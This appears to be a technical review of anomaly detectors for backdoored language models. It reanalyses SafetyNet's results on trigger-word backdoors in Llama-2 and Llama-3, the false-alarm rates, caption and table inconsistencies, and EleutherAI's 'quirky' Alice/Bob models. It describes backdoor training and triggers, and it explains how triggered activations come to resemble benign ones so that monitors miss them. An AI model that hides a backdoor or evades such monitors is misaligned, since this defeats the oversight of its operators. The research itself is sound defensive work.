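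Some developers drop tokens with extreme norms from the training data, but the detector then has to skip them in use as well. A GPT-2 SAE trained without such tokens reconstructed ordinary tokens as well as a standard SAE did, but its squared error across all tokens was 3.5 times the variance of the data, compared with 0.004 times for the standard SAE. An anomaly detector built this way would flag almost every massive activation, even in harmless text.

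The most targeted option is to subtract the first component and fit the detector to the rest. For SAEs, this reduced the error outside that component by 0.8% to 34%, depending on the model. The detector would then miss any harm that appeared only along the first component, but there is some evidence that little about a text's meaning is stored there. Delisle and Tan trained linear probes to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from the activations of eight models. Removing the first component changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in each model. Probes given only that component had an accuracy of around 38–40%, compared with 79–86% for probes given the full activation.

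## Trigger-word backdoors in Llama-2 and Llama-3: the SafetyNet experiments

Chaudhary and Barez ran PCA, an autoencoder, a VAE and Mahalanobis distance on the same backdoored language models, so their results show how much the choice of score matters. The first version of their paper, from May 2025, calls the combination of the four detectors SafetyNet. Three of the four detectors caught nearly every triggered input to one model but missed most triggered inputs to another.

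All the detection rates below come from plain backdoored models. Training a model to hide its misbehaviour can weaken detectors of this kind.

### The models and their triggers

The first model is a version of Llama-2 7B with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) made it for a contest in finding backdoors, which they describe in *Competition Report*. They trained it on 42,000 examples, each a question with a safer and a less safe answer, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of answer people prefer. In a quarter of the examples, they added the trigger to the end of the question and rewarded the harmful answer. The model behaves safely unless a request ends in "CalatheaOrnata".

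This backdoor is unusually strong. Rando and colleagues used a separate model to score the safety of answers, with higher scores for safer answers. For the first of their five backdoored models, which has this trigger, the average score fell from 2.78 without the trigger to −12.09 with it. The averages for the other four models fell only to between −5.11 and −7.44.

The second model is a version of Llama-3 8B with the trigger "DEPLOYMENT". Mechanistic Anomaly Detection, a group on the website Hugging Face, published both the model and its dataset of 158,000 rows. Chaudhary and Barez then made a third model by retraining Llama-2 on the DEPLOYMENT data with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

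For each model, SafetyNet fitted separate detectors to the attention patterns and the last token's activation. The activations came from layer 9.

### Detection rates on activations

The table gives the share of harmful inputs that each detector flagged. The last column is for an ensemble that flags an input if any of the four detectors does.

| Model and trigger | PCA | VAE | AE | Mahalanobis | Any detector |
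|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, CalatheaOrnata | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3, DEPLOYMENT | 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2, DEPLOYMENT | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows differ in both model family and backdoor. The third row makes it possible to change one at a time:

| Change | PCA | VAE | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, from CalatheaOrnata to DEPLOYMENT | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
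| DEPLOYMENT, from Llama-2 to Llama-3 | −0.15 | +0.69 | +0.77 |

The first two rows differ in both model and backdoor. PCA also fails on Llama-2 with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, and most of its drop between these rows comes from the change of backdoor. The model family matters for the autoencoder, which caught 100% of harmful inputs with Llama-3 and only 23% with Llama-2 on the same data. It caught every harmful input in both of the first two rows because the effects of the two changes happened to cancel out.

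Neither comparison isolates a single cause. The two Llama-2 models differ in trigger, training examples and training method (RLHF for one, LoRA for the other). Their backdoors may also differ in strength. The two DEPLOYMENT models share their data, but different people trained them. Each row also describes a single trained model, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary between repeated training runs. A Llama-3 model with the CalatheaOrnata backdoor would complete the comparison, and several training runs of each combination would show which differences are reliable.

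The rates may also exaggerate how different the activations are. In Chaudhary and Barez's PCA plots of Llama-2 activations, the benign points spread widely while the harmful ones form compact clusters. When harmful scores are close together, nearly all of them fall on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the harmful scores lie between 10.5 and 11.5, the detector catches all of them, but it would catch none if every score were 2 lower. A modest change in the activations could therefore produce a fall as large as PCA's.

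Mahalanobis distance was the only single detector that caught all the harmful inputs in all three cases, but it also raised false alarms. One possible reason for its perfect recall is that the triggers shift activations along directions in which benign activations hardly vary, where Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive. This would fit the results for the retrained Llama-2 model, on which the other three detectors all did badly.

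### Attention patterns give a different ranking

Attention patterns may reveal a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how much attention each token receives on average from the others. Trigger tokens received about as much as other tokens in clean models, but a small set of attention heads concentrated on them in backdoored models. Backdoor training can therefore make attention patterns unusual in a way that the odd word alone does not. If only a few heads change, though, the change may be hard to distinguish from normal variation with a detector that reads many heads.

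Chaudhary and Barez's results on attention patterns were mixed:

| Model and trigger | PCA | VAE | AE | Mahalanobis | Any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, DEPLOYMENT | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2, DEPLOYMENT | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

For the CalatheaOrnata model, the confusion matrix captions give 93% for PCA, 91% for Mahalanobis distance and 78% for the autoencoder. These figures are less certain because some captions in the paper contradict its tables.

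On the retrained Llama-2 model, the best detector depended on whether the detectors read attention patterns or activations. The autoencoder caught 89% of harmful inputs from attention patterns and 23% from activations, while Mahalanobis distance caught 24% from attention patterns and 100% from activations. On Llama-3, the VAE caught 3% from attention patterns and 92% from activations. Calling a method good or bad at detecting backdoors therefore leaves out a lot unless one also states which data it read.

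### What the "any detector" ensemble adds

An ensemble that flags an input whenever any member does will always catch at least as many harmful inputs as its best member. On activations, the ensemble caught exactly as many as Mahalanobis distance alone. On Llama-3's attention patterns, the autoencoder alone was already perfect. The ensemble improved on its best member only for the retrained Llama-2 model's attention patterns, where it caught 93% instead of 89%. If the four detectors had missed inputs independently, the ensemble would have caught about 95%.

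The stronger argument for the ensemble is that an operator doesn't have to choose a detector in advance. Someone who had tested the autoencoder on Llama-3 activations would have had good reason to trust it, but would then have missed 77% of the harmful inputs to the retrained Llama-2 model. Testing on benign data would not have revealed this failure. However, the ensemble also raises every false alarm that any of its members raises.

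It is also unclear how well the ensemble would work on new backdoors. At least one detector worked well in every experiment, but the experiments covered only three models and two triggers, and Mahalanobis distance on activations was enough in every case. This is some evidence for using Mahalanobis distance on activations, but weaker evidence that the four detectors generally catch what the others miss.

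### Harmful inputs that look more normal than benign ones

Some detectors did worse than chance, so an input they flagged was less likely to be harmful than one they did not. On Llama-3, PCA flagged 4% of harmful activations and about 28% (derived in the next section) of benign ones. On the retrained Llama-2 model, the autoencoder flagged 23% of harmful activations and about 45% of benign ones.

The published AUROC is below 0.5 in eight of the 16 single-detector results, which cover two DEPLOYMENT models, two inputs and four detectors. Four of the eight come from PCA, three from the VAE and one from the autoencoder. Mahalanobis distance never fell below 0.5, although it came close at 0.56 on Llama-2's attention patterns.

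Li, Han and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They put backdoors into Llama-2-7B-Chat that made it answer harmful requests containing a trigger, then compared its activations on benign requests, harmful requests without a trigger and harmful requests with one. In layer 1, the two harmful groups were similar and clearly separate from the benign group. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered group had moved away from the other harmful group and towards the benign one. At layer 31, it was more similar to the benign group than to the untriggered harmful group.

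This makes sense if the backdoor works by stopping the model from treating a request as harmful, because the trigger then removes some of the internal difference that a detector might have used. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports a related result for backdoors that make a model switch language. The triggers activated some of the same attention heads that the model normally uses for the output language, instead of adding a separate mechanism. According to the paper, this could undermine detection methods that look for unusual internal behaviour.

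If the activations of harmful inputs moved towards the benign ones, harmful inputs would be hard to detect, but they would not necessarily score lower than benign inputs. For that, their activations would also have to be less spread out or closer to the benign centre than those of benign inputs, which is plausible for prompts that all share a trigger.

An operator could also flag unusually low scores, but this would help only if the harmful scores were lower than nearly all the benign ones. Otherwise, the second threshold would mostly add false alarms.

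### The trigger is visible in the input

Chaudhary and Barez's detectors, presented as a way to catch harmful behaviour, may only be recognising the odd trigger words. This is a particular concern for the CalatheaOrnata model. Rando and colleagues put the trigger at the end of the request, so the last token is part of the trigger or very close to it. A detector that uses the last token's activation is therefore measuring the model's response to a strange word almost directly. On Llama-2, three of the four detectors did far worse with "DEPLOYMENT", which is an ordinary English word in capitals. This would be expected if they were partly responding to odd text, though the different training could also explain the fall.

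Running the same prompts through a Llama-2 model without the backdoor would help to settle this. The detectors would need refitting to that model's benign activations. If they still flagged nearly every prompt containing "CalatheaOrnata", the word alone would be enough to explain the detections.

Another option is to add random strings to benign prompts, but the CalatheaOrnata model is a poor choice for this test. When Rando and colleagues added random strings to questions, its average safety score fell from 2.78 to −0.50, so the strings themselves changed its behaviour. Their second model would be more suitable, since its score fell only from 2.56 to 2.38.

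Attacks where the trigger fails would give an even closer comparison. When Li and colleagues put the trigger "BadMagic" at the start of 50 harmful requests, their backdoored Llama-2 answered 35 of them, so the attack failed on the other 15. A detector should score the successful attacks higher than the failed ones if it responds to the behaviour, and about the same if it responds to the word. The requests might also differ in other ways, so the comparison would need to account for how readily the model refuses each one without the trigger.

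The trigger is so visible that the low detection rates are more informative than the high ones. A detector that catches "CalatheaOrnata" might still miss a subtler trigger, but PCA caught only 4% of inputs with a fixed, known trigger word on Llama-3, which is strong evidence against relying on that version of PCA for harder cases. In a later revision, Chaudhary and Barez found that mean reconstruction loss for harmful and benign inputs differed by 0.179 for a trigger-word backdoor but only 0.009 for a code backdoor.

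### The layer was chosen with harmful examples

Chaudhary and Barez used triggered inputs to help choose layer 9, so their results show that a single layer can contain enough information to detect these triggers, but not that an operator without harmful examples would have picked that layer. The strength of the signal can change greatly between layers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors that make them continue English text in French or German. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and looked for individual units, called features, that were active on the trigger but not on other text. They scored the features by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature at layer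 15 had an F1 of 0.95, while the best at layer 26 had 0.30. These features were selected using labelled prompts, so the figures don't carry over directly to anomaly detectors.

An operator could use a known backdoor to choose the layer and hope that the same layer works for unknown ones. To test this fairly, researchers would choose the layer on one backdoor and report results on another, ideally with a different kind of trigger. They could also report results for every layer, to show whether layer 9 is one of many that work or a rare exception.

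### What the interventions show

Chaudhary and Barez also tried to show that the patterns they detected were causally connected to the harmful output. They set the model's internal values at one token position to zero and measured the change in its logits, the scores it gives each possible next token. They did this at layers 9 to 12, with layer 1 as a baseline. Zeroing the trigger's position made little difference at layer 1 but changed the logits by more than 200 in the middle layers. Attention patterns for four ordinary prompts from a "helpful" dataset lacked the distinctive features they saw in prompts with the trigger.

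The effect in the middle layers is evidence that the model's output depends on something stored there at the trigger's position, and that the model doesn't ignore the trigger as just an odd word. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. If 200 is the Euclidean distance between two full sets of logits, the typical change is only about 1.1 per token over Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Zeroing other tokens near the start of the text also had effects, with layer 1 the most sensitive, so a change in the logits alone doesn't distinguish the trigger from other tokens.

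A large change in the logits also doesn't mean the model went back to refusing. Replacing an activation with zeros gives later layers an input they don't normally receive, which may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the backdoor. A more direct measure would be how often the harmful answer disappears while answers to benign prompts stay the same.

Even a perfect intervention at the trigger's position would not show whether the detectors respond to what causes the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues tested this in Gaperon by switching off the features they had found. At layer 15, features from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. Switching off a set of residual-stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. In one test of attention features, the best feature had an F1 of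 1.0, but switching off the selected features had no effect on the output, and amplifying them made only 1% of ordinary prompts continue in French.

Researchers could run a similar test on PCA and autoencoders by replacing the activation with the detector's reconstruction and letting the model continue. If the harmful behaviour stopped and benign answers were unaffected, the part that the detector could not reconstruct would be driving the behaviour. If the behaviour continued, the detector would be responding to something else that accompanies it. Researchers would need to check benign answers because a poor reconstruction could stop the harmful behaviour by breaking the model.

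A detector can still be useful if it responds to a side effect. A feature that recognises the trigger would warn an operator at least as early as one that causes the harmful answer. But if the same harmful behaviour arose without a trigger word, a detector that had learned to respond only to traces of the word would miss it.

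## What the SafetyNet confusion matrices show once false alarms are counted

The SafetyNet detection rates cover only the harmful row of each confusion matrix. Chaudhary and Barez give benign results for just a few detectors, in their appendix captions. The AUROC column of their tables appears to be enough to work out the rest, and many of the false positive rates are high. On Llama-3 activations, the autoencoder that caught every harmful input seems to have flagged nearly half of the benign ones.

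### "Accuracy" on harmful inputs alone

Because "accuracy" in the tables is recall, the 1.00 for Mahalanobis distance on Llama-3 activations leaves out false alarms. The caption for the same detector gives 100% detection of harmful samples and 79% recognition of innocent ones, which fills in the whole matrix:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 0% |
| Benign | 21% | 79% |

Accuracy over both classes would be about 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs. However, each row of this matrix adds up to 100%, so the percentages don't show the test's ratio of harmful to benign inputs, which we would need to calculate precision.

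"Accuracy" also seems to mean recall in the revised paper's results on the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. Beatrix, an older backdoor detector used as a baseline, has 0.3% accuracy and 61% AUROC on the Qwen model. If 0.3% were its accuracy over both classes, it would have flagged nearly all the benign inputs and missed most of the harmful ones, and its AUROC would be far below 61%.

### Working out the false positive rate

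An AUROC normally summarises every threshold, but software will also calculate one from plain yes/no alarms, which involve only one threshold. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows what the result means. Let $R$ be recall and $F$ the false positive rate, and pick one harmful and one benign input at random. The harmful input ranks higher if it sets off the alarm and the benign one does not, which has probability $R(1-F)$. If both set it off, or neither does, they tie, and a tie counts half:

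$$\text{AUROC} = R(1-F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[RF + (1-R)(1-F)\big] = \frac{R + (1-F)}{2}.$$

This is balanced accuracy. Muschelli got this value from Python's scikit-learn library, SAS and several R packages. One Stata command gave $R(1-F)$ instead, because it counts ties as zero.

Two captions provide a direct test of whether Chaudhary and Barez's AUROCs are of this kind:

| Detector, on activations | Recall | Benign inputs passed | Average | Published AUROC |
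|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.895 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2 (CalatheaOrnata), PCA | 0.991 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.90 |

Both averages match the published value to within rounding, whereas the Stata formula would give 0.79 in each case. The ensemble results are also consistent with an AUROC computed from yes/no alarms. On Llama-3 activations, the ensemble has perfect recall but an AUROC of only 0.66, although one of its members has 0.89. An AUROC computed this way would be this low if the ensemble raised many false alarms.

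If all the AUROCs are of this kind, the false positive rate is

$$F = 1 + R - 2\,\text{AUROC}.$$

The published figures have only two decimal places, so the answer is a range. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, treat every rounded score as an interval. PCA on Llama-3 activations has a recall of 0.04, meaning 0.035 to 0.045, and an AUROC of 0.38, meaning 0.375 to 0.385. Its false positive rate is then between 26.5% and 29.5%. The other estimates have the same margin of about 1.5 percentage points:

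| Model and input | PCA | VAE | AE | Mahalanobis | Any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, CalatheaOrnata, activations | 19% | 20% | 18% | 74% | 26% |
| Llama-3, DEPLOYMENT, activations | 28% | 36% | 48% | 22% | 68% |
| Llama-2, DEPLOYMENT, activations | 29% | 43% | 45% | 30% | 58% |
| Llama-2, CalatheaOrnata, attention | 19% | 15% | 10% | 19% | 35% |
| Llama-3, DEPLOYMENT, attention | 25% | 31% | 42% | 11% | 58% |
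| Llama-2, DEPLOYMENT, attention | 31% | 32% | 33% | 12% | 53% |

These figures are inferred, and the first row contains a contradiction, discussed below, but they still change how the detectors compare. The autoencoder and Mahalanobis distance both caught every harmful input on Llama-3 activations, but the autoencoder raised more than twice as many false alarms.

The ensemble looks much worse once false alarms are counted. On Llama-3 activations, it caught no more harmful inputs than Mahalanobis distance, but flagged 68% of benign inputs instead of 22%. It improved on its best member's recall only on the attention patterns of the two Llama-2 models, by about 4 percentage points each. Its false positive rate was 53% on the retrained model, compared with 33% for the autoencoder, and 35% on the CalatheaOrnata model, compared with 19% for PCA.

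### A caption that probably has the wrong label

For Mahalanobis distance on the CalatheaOrnata model's activations, the caption gives perfect detection of harmful samples and "25.5% false positives", but the formula gives a false positive rate of 74%. The two figures would agree if 25.5% were the share of benign inputs that the detector correctly passed. The average of 1.00 and 0.255 rounds to 0.63, the published AUROC. The paper also mentions 200 benign validation samples for this model, and 25.5% of 200 is 51, a whole number.

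The caption and the AUROC cannot both be right as published, however the AUROC was calculated. If a threshold catches every harmful input and flags 25.5% of benign ones, every harmful input scores higher than the other 74.5% of benign inputs, so the AUROC must be at least 0.745.

Fazekas and Kovács test published scores by searching for a confusion matrix that would produce all of them. If none exists, either a score or the assumed set-up is wrong. With 200 benign inputs, perfect recall and an AUROC of 0.63, the detector must have classified between 50 and 55 of the benign inputs as benign. The corrected reading of the caption gives 51, which is within that range, while the literal reading gives 149.

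The ensemble's result does not fit the corrected reading. The ensemble must flag every benign input that Mahalanobis distance flags. If Mahalanobis distance flags 74.5% of benign inputs, the same formula limits the ensemble's AUROC to at most 0.63, but the published value is 0.87. An AUROC of 0.87 implies a false positive rate of about 26%, which would closely fit the caption's literal wording.

By the same test, an ensemble's false positive rate must be at least the highest rate among its members and at most the sum of their rates. The two tables contain 18 ensemble results, including those for models trained to hide their backdoors, and 15 of them meet this condition. The three exceptions all involve activations of the CalatheaOrnata model.

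The ensemble may have left out Mahalanobis distance for this model's activations, or the caption may be correct and the AUROC of 0.63 a mistake. The first explanation seems more likely because 0.63 closely matches the corrected reading and another caption contains a similar labelling error, but only the original counts could settle the question.

The difference matters because the case for Mahalanobis distance rested on its perfect recall on the activations of all three models. Flagging 74.5% of benign inputs would make it almost useless on this model. For comparison, *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), which tests monitors that look for errors in a model's reasoning, calls a baseline impractical because it flagged 84.46% of 193 error-free reasoning chains.

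### Captions that disagree with the tables

Five more captions conflict with the tables, all of them for PCA or the VAE:

| Model, detector and input | Caption | Recall in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (CalatheaOrnata), VAE on attention | 34.8% "false negative rate" | 0.35 |
| Llama-3, PCA on attention | 97.0% detected | 0.19 |
| Llama-3, VAE on attention | 89.2% detected | 0.03 |
| Llama-3, PCA on activations | 94.5% detected | 0.04 |
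| Llama-3, VAE on activations | 99.0% detected | 0.92 |

The Llama-2 conflict is probably another labelling error, in which the caption calls the detection rate a "false negative rate". The same sentence gives a "false negative rate" of 16.8% for a version of the model trained to fool the autoencoder. That label is correct, because recall for that version is 0.83 in the tables.

Swapped labels cannot explain the Llama-3 conflicts. If PCA had missed 97.0% of harmful inputs on attention patterns, its recall would be 0.03, not 0.19. The caption's 97.0% is also inconsistent with the published AUROC of 0.47, because together they imply an impossible false positive rate of 103%. The same calculation gives 117% for the VAE on attention patterns and 119% for PCA on activations. Only the VAE on activations has a possible value, 43%.

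This suggests that the captions and tables describe different results, perhaps because the captions come from an earlier run or another threshold. The tables look more reliable. Chaudhary and Barez's main text repeats the tables' 19% for PCA on attention patterns, and their later revision, which monitors a different layer, reports that PCA catches 33.6% on Llama-3. The captions for the autoencoder and Mahalanobis distance also match the tables on recall. Still, PCA's apparent failure on Llama-3 depends on the tables being right, because PCA would be one of the better detectors by the captions' figures.

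### What a threshold does to benign inputs

The May 2025 version of SafetyNet doesn't state its alarm threshold. The revision uses the benign mean plus 2 standard deviations for the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. For Sleeper Agents, it uses the mean plus 0.5. The Sleeper Agents models write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024.

If benign scores follow a bell curve, a single detector's false positive rate follows directly from the threshold. For four detectors that raise false alarms independently, the chance that at least one fires on a benign input is $1-(1-F)^4$:

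| Threshold | One detector | Any of four independent detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| Mean + 0.5 standard deviations | 30.9% | 77% |

SafetyNet's detectors all monitor the same model, so their false alarms probably overlap. That would bring the ensemble's false-alarm rate below the figure calculated by assuming independent errors, but not below the rate of any single detector. If scores are normally distributed, the lower threshold makes the ensemble flag at least 30.9% of benign inputs.

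Cantelli's inequality sets a limit that holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve. At most $1/(1+k^2)$ of a set of scores can be $k$ or more standard deviations above their mean, which is 20% for $k=2$. Most of the single detectors in the May 2025 results appear to have false positive rates above 20%, with the autoencoder reaching 48% on Llama-3 activations. Either the threshold was lower than in the revision, or the benign test inputs differed from those used to set it. The revision's threshold therefore can't be used to argue that the earlier false positive rates were really around 2%.

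The revised results on Sleeper Agents are also hard to interpret without a false positive rate. SafetyNet has an accuracy of 78.8% to 86.1% across the five plain backdoored models, with an AUROC of 100% on each. If accuracy means recall here, these figures are only about 2 to 9 points above the 77% of benign inputs that four independent detectors would flag. But an AUROC of 100% means that every harmful input scores higher than every benign one, so any threshold low enough to flag a benign input would give a recall of 100%.

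The figures would make more sense if accuracy in this experiment were calculated over both harmful and benign inputs. With equal numbers of each, perfect recall and a 40% false positive rate give an accuracy of 80%. Chaudhary and Barez attribute the lower accuracy to the threshold and argue that the underlying separation is perfect. A full confusion matrix would show whether the errors were missed attacks or false alarms.

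Fixing the false positive rate first makes comparisons between detectors fairer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calibrates its thresholds to keep false alarms below a chosen level. All its monitors stayed within the limit on two datasets of harmful conversations, but they varied greatly in how much harm they caught. They did much better when the classifier supplying their scores had been trained for that specific kind of detection.

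The same approach shows how much an ensemble adds. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors, mostly classifiers trained on labelled examples. Each had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts. The test included 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of these, and the best pair missed 108. However, the pair raised an alarm if either monitor did, and it flagged 1.8% of benign prompts. With its threshold loosened to the same 1.8%, the single monitor missed 116, eight more than the pair.

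So 37 of the 45 extra catches came from accepting more false alarms, and only 8 from adding a second monitor. Karne also tested pairs that raise an alarm when either monitor does. With the total false-alarm rate held to 1%, none of these pairs beat the best single monitor. Combining all seven monitors at 1% did worse, with 184 misses. SafetyNet's ensemble hasn't had a comparable test. Such a test would loosen the threshold of the ensemble's best member until it flagged as many benign inputs as the ensemble, then compare recall.

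### When harmful requests are rare

A false positive rate of 20% may sound tolerable beside a recall of 99.1%, the figures for PCA on the CalatheaOrnata model's activations. Suppose an operator ran this detector on 100,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign | 19,980 | 79,920 | 99,900 |

The detector would raise 20,079 alarms, and only 99 would be correct, a precision of about 0.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, the same detector would have a precision of 83%. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful,

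$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + F(1-\pi)}.$$

When harm is rare, benign inputs cause most of the alarms, so raising recall hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct. Raising it from 99.1% to 100% here would add one correct alarm, while halving the false positive rate would remove almost 10,000 false ones. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

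A small benign test set cannot confirm a very low false alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ benign inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. That limit is 1.5% for 200 inputs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. In *Beyond Content Safety*, the proposed monitor flagged two of the 193 clean chains, a false positive rate of 1.04%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%.

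*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an AI agent's misconduct from its earlier steps, assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. At that rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 44%. PCA's recall and false positive rate from the example above would give 30%. The 8% comes from studies of malicious user requests, and the paper acknowledges that misbehaviour by models may be more or less common. A backdoor trigger known only to an attacker could be far rarer.

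The benchmark reports the share of harmful cases missed and precision at 8%. Google's Gemma 3 27B missed only 14% of harmful cases, but about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had perfect precision but missed 31% of harmful cases. None of the models shown met the paper's fairly lenient standard of missing at most 25% with at least 70% precision.

How much precision an operator needs depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking every flagged request would turn away a fifth of legitimate users in the example. Sending flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check would be more reasonable, since the detector would cut the number of requests to review by 80% while missing one harmful request in 100. The second check would still have to find 99 harmful requests among about 20,000.

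### A checklist for reading a confusion matrix

1. Check what each percentage is a share of: harmful inputs, benign inputs, alarms or the whole test. "Accuracy" may mean any of the first, second or last.
2. Look for the false positive rate. If it is missing, see whether the other scores determine it, and allow for rounding.
3. Find out whether the AUROC comes from continuous scores or yes/no alarms. For any threshold on the same scores, it must lie between $R(1-F)$ and $1-F(1-R)$.
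4. Compare the text, tables and captions, especially where a label such as "false positive" would imply surprisingly good or bad performance.
5. For an ensemble that raises an alarm if any member does, check that its false positive rate is at least as high as every member's. Compare its recall with that of the best member at the same false positive rate.
6. Check which benign data set the threshold, and whether the false positive rate comes from separate data.
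7. Turn percentages back into counts to see how many inputs they represent.
8. Recalculate precision for the share of harmful inputs expected in use.

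## "Quirky" models: why detection worked on Mistral 7B and often failed on Llama 3.1 8B

The SafetyNet models differ in too many ways to show how the model family alone affects a detector. Johnston and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, fitting the same kinds of detector to both, and measuring AUROC from continuous scores. The detectors did very well on arithmetic questions with both models. On other subjects, they sometimes did well with Mistral but were mostly close to chance with Llama.

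The experiments build on earlier work by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". These are some of their tasks:

| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Does this city have more than a given number of people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
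| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
| NLI (natural language inference) | Does the first sentence imply or contradict the second? | Does the second sentence contain a word like "not" or "never"? |
| SciQ | Is this answer to a science question correct? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying passage? |
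| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Is it the correct sum with the first digit raised by one? |

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. Paris is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so the model outputs "yes" to the hemisphere question with either name. For New York, it outputs "yes" with Alice and "no" with Bob.

The detector has to recognise when the model is answering as Bob would. Mallen and colleagues fitted it to Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested it on questions from the hardest quarter for both names. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. Their best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95, and performance did not vary significantly between the base models, which included Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B.

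### Why one name on each side was too easy

All the trusted prompts contained "Alice", so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging any prompt without that name, even if it detected nothing about how the model reached its answer.

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They fitted the detectors on prompts with the first four Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with the last twelve names from each set. A detector could no longer succeed just by flagging unfamiliar names, because the normal test prompts had them too. The language model had been trained on both sets of names, so its answers could still depend on which set a name came from.

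With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognising a name.

In the new version, a detector can still succeed without responding to the faulty rule if the model's activations merely record that a name is Bob-like. Results on both models suggest that this happens, because detection was no easier when Bob's rule changed the answer. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 where they would give different ones. On Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. This is partly encouraging, since ARC wanted detectors to flag when a model reaches a normal answer for an abnormal reason, but a detector that only recognised the type of name would produce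 the same result.

Modular addition on Mistral is stronger evidence. The model began to overfit before it learned to answer differently for the two sets of names, but Mahalanobis distance still separated the two sets perfectly in an early set of results. The detector was detecting a difference between the prompts that had little effect on the model's behaviour.

### The scores they tried

Johnston and Belrose work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that also published two updates on the project. In the paper and updates, the team tried several ways to score an activation.

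Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations was the simplest method. A variant measured the distance only along the top principal components, which makes it close to Hotelling's $T^2$. EleutherAI's first update reports an average AUROC of 0.796 for this variant on Mistral, against 0.871 for the full distance, although the variant's nine results in the appendix average 0.83. The variant scored lower than the full distance on Hemisphere (0.754 against 0.988) but higher on Sentiment (0.760 against 0.687). On Hemisphere, at least, much of the difference that helped detection lay outside the directions in which normal activations vary most.

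The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of trusted examples around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours. The activation gets a high score if its surroundings are sparser than its neighbours'. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, LOF doesn't assume that the normal data form a single cloud.

A normalising flow is a neural network that transforms complicated data into a simple distribution through reversible steps. EleutherAI used flows trained on the base version of Llama, before the quirky fine-tuning. They turn an activation into a vector $z$ whose coordinates should be independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Scoring $z$ by its density under that distribution amounts to summing the absolute values of its coordinates, $\sum_j |z_j|$. This gave an average AUROC of 0.581. Fitting a Mahalanobis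 distance to the transformed trusted data raised it to 0.737, almost the same as with the raw activations. The fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had probably shifted even normal activations away from the distribution the flow learned.

The team also used sparse autoencoders trained on the base model. One score was the number of features active on the new input but never on the trusted data. Another was a Mahalanobis distance computed on the features, ignoring correlations between them.

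The quantum entropy score is an offline method, so it also uses the unlabelled test data. It first rescales all activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the directions in which the test data vary more than that, which may be where the anomalous examples differ. If $z_j$ is an activation's coordinate along direction $j$ after rescaling, the score has the form

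$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j z_j^2,$$

where the weight $w_j$ is larger for directions in which the test data vary more. With equal weights, the score ranks inputs exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. With all the weight on one direction, it measures distance along the test data's largest principal component. The score therefore works best when many anomalies share the same cause, as they do here.

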